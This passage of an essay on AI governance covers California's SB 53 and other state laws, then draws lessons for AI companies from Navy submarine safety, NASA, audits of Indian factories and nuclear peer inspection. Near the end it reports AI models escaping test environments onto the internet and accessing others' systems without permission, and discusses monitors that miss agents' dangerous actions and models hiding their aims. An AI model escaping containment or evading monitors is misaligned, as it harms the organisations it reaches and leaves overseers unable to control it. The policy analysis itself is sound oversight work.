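Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously, update them every month on the investigation, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the law but welcomes its protection of internal reporting. The quarterly reports could also make directors more answerable than legislators intended. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and a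 director who has received a written warning will find it harder to tell a Delaware court that the board knew nothing.

It was unclear at first which companies SB 53's whistleblower protections applied to. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large developer under the law, although Anthropic had already published a framework to comply with it. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual report on employees' disclosures, which should give outsiders a first idea of whether anyone uses the protections.

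None of these rules gives engineers the immunity that pilots can get by reporting their own accidental mistakes. An engineer who accidentally exposes a model's reasoning to its grader, and admits it, could still be punished for the mistake. California forbids punishing a covered employee for a protected report, but the error may not be serious enough for the report to qualify, and the company could still try to show that it was punishing the employee for the error, not the report. The EU code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this may reassure companies more than their staff.

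Illinois will join New York on 1 January 2027 under a law that its governor signed in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law will require outside audits from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's rules on internal whistleblower reports as stronger than those in the other states.

The federal government could still undo the state laws. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reports that President Trump ordered a crackdown on state AI regulation in December 2025. The order cannot cancel a law by itself. The Commerce Department must first refer the law to the Justice Department, which must then sue and persuade a court to block it, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. As of August 2026, it was still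 unclear whether the government would challenge the three states' laws, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). California's law appears to remain in force.

A private lawsuit by SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, may be a more immediate threat. It challenges a different California law, which requires AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeal court ruling could nullify other disclosure rules too. Such a ruling would threaten SB 53's requirement to publish frameworks more than its ban on retaliation, which does not force companies to tell the public anything. SB 53 is also written so that one part can survive if a court strikes down another.

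Congress could override the state laws directly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would do so for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft, reported in September, that would also override them but would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models. Those measures could put much more pressure on companies than a $1m fine, but each firm would still decide which of its executives, if any, has to answer for a failure.

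## Which changes to an organisation raise the safety effort it delivers?

After a submarine accident in 1963, the US Navy gave some of its engineers the power to stop unsafe work, and it has kept the arrangement since. Making an executive personally liable for failures does not give a company's engineers this power.

### Submarines after Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a test dive in the Atlantic, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater. The reactor then shut down, and the crew could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface. During Thresher's last overhaul, the shipyard had used ultrasound to test 145 joints of the same type and found about 14% below standard. The submarine had roughly 3,000 such joints, most of which the yard left untested. At the same rate, more than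 400 of the 3,000 may have been below standard.

By the end of the year the Navy had created a programme called SUBSAFE. Its only aims are to keep the sea out of the hull and to make sure the submarine can surface if water gets in. Before a submarine may dive to its full depth, staff must produce "objective quality evidence" for every part that matters to those aims. This means a measurement, test result or record that somebody else can check, so a trusted engineer's assurance isn't enough.

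SUBSAFE also divides authority. A programme manager controls the money and the schedule, a separate group of engineers sets the technical requirements, and a safety office audits the evidence. The manager can choose among options that the engineers have accepted, but only the engineers can waive a requirement. A manager who is running late and wants a waiver therefore has to persuade engineers who aren't responsible for the deadline.

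Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, in 1968. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, because the Navy had postponed part of the work to get it back to sea. Nobody has established why it sank, so we can't say the missing work would have saved it.

The comparison with 1915 flatters SUBSAFE, since many of the early submarines were primitive. In the 18 years before SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three submarines, and the other two sank after a battery explosion and a collision. If failures like Thresher's happen once every 18 years, we would expect 3.5 of them in the next 63 years. The chance of having none is

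e^(−3.5) ≈ 0.03,

so luck is an unlikely explanation for the certified submarines' record, though better designs and materials probably helped too.

SUBSAFE's main weakness is that people can fake the evidence. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests for more than 240 batches of steel for submarine castings, about half the steel the foundry made for the Navy. The Navy had the paperwork it asked for and did not notice until one of the metallurgist's colleagues found altered records.

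### NASA's independent engineers

NASA tried to copy the Navy's separation of powers after the space shuttle Columbia broke apart in February 2003, killing seven astronauts. During the flight, engineers worried that a piece of foam had damaged the wing, but managers did not pursue their requests for pictures of the wing. The accident investigation board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the technical requirements and every waiver of them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

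NASA set up such an authority under its chief engineer before the shuttles flew again, though it later moved much of the work to the engineering departments of its field centres. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the chief safety officer opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because they feared that more foam would come loose. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

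The independent engineers did not have a veto, but they had more influence than the engineers who opposed Challenger's launch in 1986. Griffin, who had the final say, heard their objection, gave a reason for rejecting it, and was clearly responsible for the decision. The safe landing doesn't prove that he was right.

The shuttle's later record can't tell us much about the reform either. Two of the first 113 flights ended in disaster, and all 22 flights after Columbia returned safely. If the risk had not changed at all, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been

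(111/113)²² ≈ 0.68.

Barkett and colleagues want AI companies to give safety staff a power to halt releases that managers under pressure to launch can't override. They also want companies to record every safety objection and answer it in writing. Written answers would be much easier to introduce, since a chief executive gives up no authority by explaining a decision. A veto is harder to make independent because the chief executive usually wants to launch too, so the board or somebody outside the company would need to protect the staff who hold it.

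### Who pays the auditor?

Outside auditors don't report to the company's managers, but they often depend on the company for work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that might pollute heavily must get their emissions audited every year and send the audit to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

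The plants chose and paid their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped some readings. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants in two industrial regions, left 240 of them under the old rules, and randomly selected the other 233 for four changes:

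- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned to it at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when the true figure was 59%. Across all pollutants, 29% of audits falsely put a reading below the limit. The four changes made such false reports 80% less common. Some auditors worked in both groups of plants at the same time and were more truthful in the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

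The plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. These plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, it had temporarily cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of the plants.

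Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so their results don't show how much each one contributed. The repeat measurements may have mattered a lot. If each reading has a 20% chance of being measured again, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has about an 89% chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). The Navy might have caught the metallurgist in Tacoma much sooner if it had retested a random fifth of the steel.

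According to the article, the results may not apply to other industries or countries. But in a later summary, Duflo and colleagues call it reasonable to assume that adapted versions of the reforms would work similarly elsewhere. Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* attributes the adoption partly to the regulator's involvement from the start, when it approved the changes and joined the study team.

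### Auditors for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed audits in which outside experts would see confidential information about AI companies' models, security and decisions. Auditors would interview staff and examine how the company divides its computing power, so they could notice, for example, that a safety team had never received the chips it was promised. Their conclusions would expire automatically when an important assumption stopped being true, since a model can change within days.

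The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches current best practice. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

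Brundage and colleagues also address the problem seen in Gujarat. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, and they want standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They recommend an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and urge research into ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies. Barkett and colleagues go further and say that the funding should not come from the companies at all.

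The first large commitment to outside audits came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that companies should have: controls that monitor their models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

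The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In December they agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that they also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

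| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | No separate funding announced |
| Who checks the auditor | Almost nobody | Engineers who repeat 20% of readings | Nobody specified |
| Who outside the company must see the report | The regulator | The regulator | Nobody specified |
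| What a bad report can lead to | Fines or closure, but rarely used for enforcement | Fines or closure | The board should make sure the company fixes the problem |

In these respects the Accord is closer to Gujarat's old system than its new one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the Accord for not defining who may audit, what makes an auditor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound. An auditor could approve controls it had helped the company design, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of the audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than they protect people.

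The Accord might still increase the safety effort that companies deliver. Critical reports should at least reach the directors, and companies may be more open with an auditor whose report stays private. Without waiting for a law, the six companies could also pay into a common fund, let an outside body assign auditors at random from an approved list, and have a second team repeat some of each auditor's tests.

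Repeating tests of an AI model would be harder than in Gujarat, where two teams could measure the same chimney with the same equipment. Two honest auditors may get different results from the same model because they question it differently. The companies could choose at random only among auditors with the right skills whom they can trust with their secrets, and there may be few of them.

### Inspection by peers

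The US nuclear industry found qualified inspectors by borrowing them from other power plants. In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers from other companies to watch staff at work. It then grades the plant and tells the industry's chief executives how the plants compare. A poor grade is embarrassing and can raise the plant's insurance premiums.

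In a 1994 book, the political scientist Joseph Rees called the companies "hostages of each other". A meltdown at the worst plant could turn the public against all the companies, so even the best operators had a reason to help the worst. The average number of unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to less than one by 2000. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the government regulator had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

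Peer pressure sometimes failed until the regulator acted. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board of directors, and top executives left.

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only about a centimetre of lining to hold in the cooling water. The damage had grown for years without inspectors from INPO or the regulator finding it.

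AI companies would find peer inspection harder to accept than electricity companies did. In 1979 most American electricity companies had a local monopoly, so they lost little by showing their methods to one another. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Google's training systems could learn things worth billions of dollars. Although a disaster at one AI company could hurt them all, a smaller failure might only send that company's customers to a rival.

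AI companies could start by comparing failures on a problem they share and have little commercial reason to hide, such as keeping AI agents inside their test environments. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models got onto the internet during tests and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed testing incidents. The signatories of the Accord have promised to meet regularly to agree on best practices, and they could use those meetings to compare what went wrong.

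### Making the safe way the easy way

Building a safety procedure into the tools staff use can make it happen every time, with little extra work to ensure compliance. Otherwise, inspectors have to keep returning to check that staff still follow it. In some hospitals, for example, nurses scan barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine, and a computer warns them if the two don't match. Poon and colleagues (2010) observed about 14,000 doses at a Boston hospital that was introducing such a system. Errors unrelated to timing affected 11.5% of doses in units without the scanners and 6.8% in units with them.

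Nurses can also get around barcode checks. Koppel and colleagues (2008) studied barcode systems in several hospitals and found 15 kinds of workaround. Some staff kept copies of patients' barcodes on carts or door frames and scanned those instead of the wristband, so the computer recorded a check that had not happened. They often had practical reasons, such as a wristband that wouldn't scan or a dead battery. The hospitals could learn more from fixing these problems than from telling nurses to try harder.

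An AI company could similarly build its training software so that a grader receives a model's written reasoning only if somebody deliberately turns that on, and have the software record who did. New teams would then follow the rule against giving graders the reasoning, even without knowing it existed. OpenAI's detector for exposed reasoning, by contrast, catches the mistake only after somebody has made it.

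Shared tools also spread their own faults. Suppose 40 teams each write their own training software, and each has a 10% chance of exposing the reasoning. On average, four teams will get it wrong. If they all use one shared tool with a 2% chance of the same fault, the average falls to 0.8 teams, but any fault affects all 40. The company should still prefer the shared tool in most cases, and spend some of the time it saves on testing that tool.

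### Can organisations prevent rare disasters?

Since the 1980s, researchers have disagreed about how much any of these changes can achieve. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, which did dangerous work under pressure with remarkably few serious accidents. They and the psychologist Karl Weick explained this partly by constant training, backup for important tasks, and close attention to small failures. These organisations also gave authority over a problem to whoever knew most about it. In one story from this research, a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where an engine could suck it in. The crew sent the planes in the air to land elsewhere, found the tool, and held a ceremony the next day to commend the seaman.

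The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly leads to the next and leaves no time to intervene. Complexity requires letting the people on the spot improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control, and Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both. The Berkeley group replied that carriers switch between the two, with a strict hierarchy for routine work and more freedom in an emergency.

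Perrow also argued that safety devices can cause accidents. In 1966, part of the fuel in the Fermi reactor near Detroit melted after a metal plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. The builders had added the plate late in construction, as a safety measure.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories on the US military's control of nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The case should have favoured the more optimistic theory, because there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion, but Sagan found a long series of near misses. In January 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an early-warning radar base in Greenland. It was flying there as a safeguard, so that if commanders lost contact with the base, the crew could tell them whether it had been attacked. A nuclear explosion in the crash might have destroyed the base and looked exactly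 like an attack on it.

Adding a safeguard can also reduce risk less than expected, because it shares a weakness with existing safeguards or because people take more risks once they feel protected. Suppose an AI company uses a monitor that misses 10% of its agents' dangerous actions. If it adds a second monitor that also misses 10%, and the two fail independently, only 1% of dangerous actions get past both. But if both monitors use the same underlying model, they may miss the same 10%. If they do, and the company feels safe enough to run twice as many agents, twice as many dangerous actions will go undetected as with one monitor.

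The dispute is hard to settle because each side can explain almost any outcome. After an accident, an optimist can say the organisation wasn't a highly reliable one, and after a long safe period, a pessimist can say the accident hasn't happened yet. But the two sides conflict less than they seem to. Perrow distinguished between accidents that arise from unforeseen combinations of failures and those in which an ordinary part fails, and SUBSAFE was designed mainly to prevent the second kind.

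Perrow did not count Challenger as a normal accident either, because NASA's engineers knew about the problem with the seals. GM's engineers knew that the Cobalt stalled, and Texas City's managers knew that its equipment was in poor repair. Some accidents may well be inevitable, but that is a poor excuse for a company that ignored a fault it knew about.

### Which of these conditions do AI companies have?

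The Navy and the organisations the Berkeley group studied used technology that they understood well and that changed slowly. A submarine may serve for 30 years, whereas AI companies release a new model every few months. A test that worked on the old model may miss what is new in the next. Barkett and colleagues observe that Boeing went wrong despite five decades of experience with the 737, while no leading AI company is much more than ten years old.

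AI companies also know less than the Navy did about what could go wrong. The Navy could list every pipe that might flood a submarine and specify how strong each joint had to be. Nobody can yet write a similar list for a model that might hide its aims, or say which measurement would show that it has no hidden aims. An AI company could therefore copy SUBSAFE's organisation chart and still have no "objective quality evidence" for its engineers to review.

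Money is less of an obstacle than time. The leading AI companies can afford large safety teams, though the money may not reach them, as happened with OpenAI's Superalignment team. But a company that delays a product for safety work can lose customers to its rivals. The Navy had a Soviet rival, but it did not lose customers if a submarine spent an extra six months in the yard.

Some AI hazards are understood well enough for SUBSAFE's methods to apply. A company can require that an agent under test be unable to reach the internet, check this by attacking its own test environment, and forbid the test until independent staff have seen the results of that attack. It can guard against theft of a model's weights in much the same way. SUBSAFE left out navigation so that it could be strict about flooding. In 2005 the submarine USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed, killing one sailor,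 but its hull held and the crew brought it to the surface.
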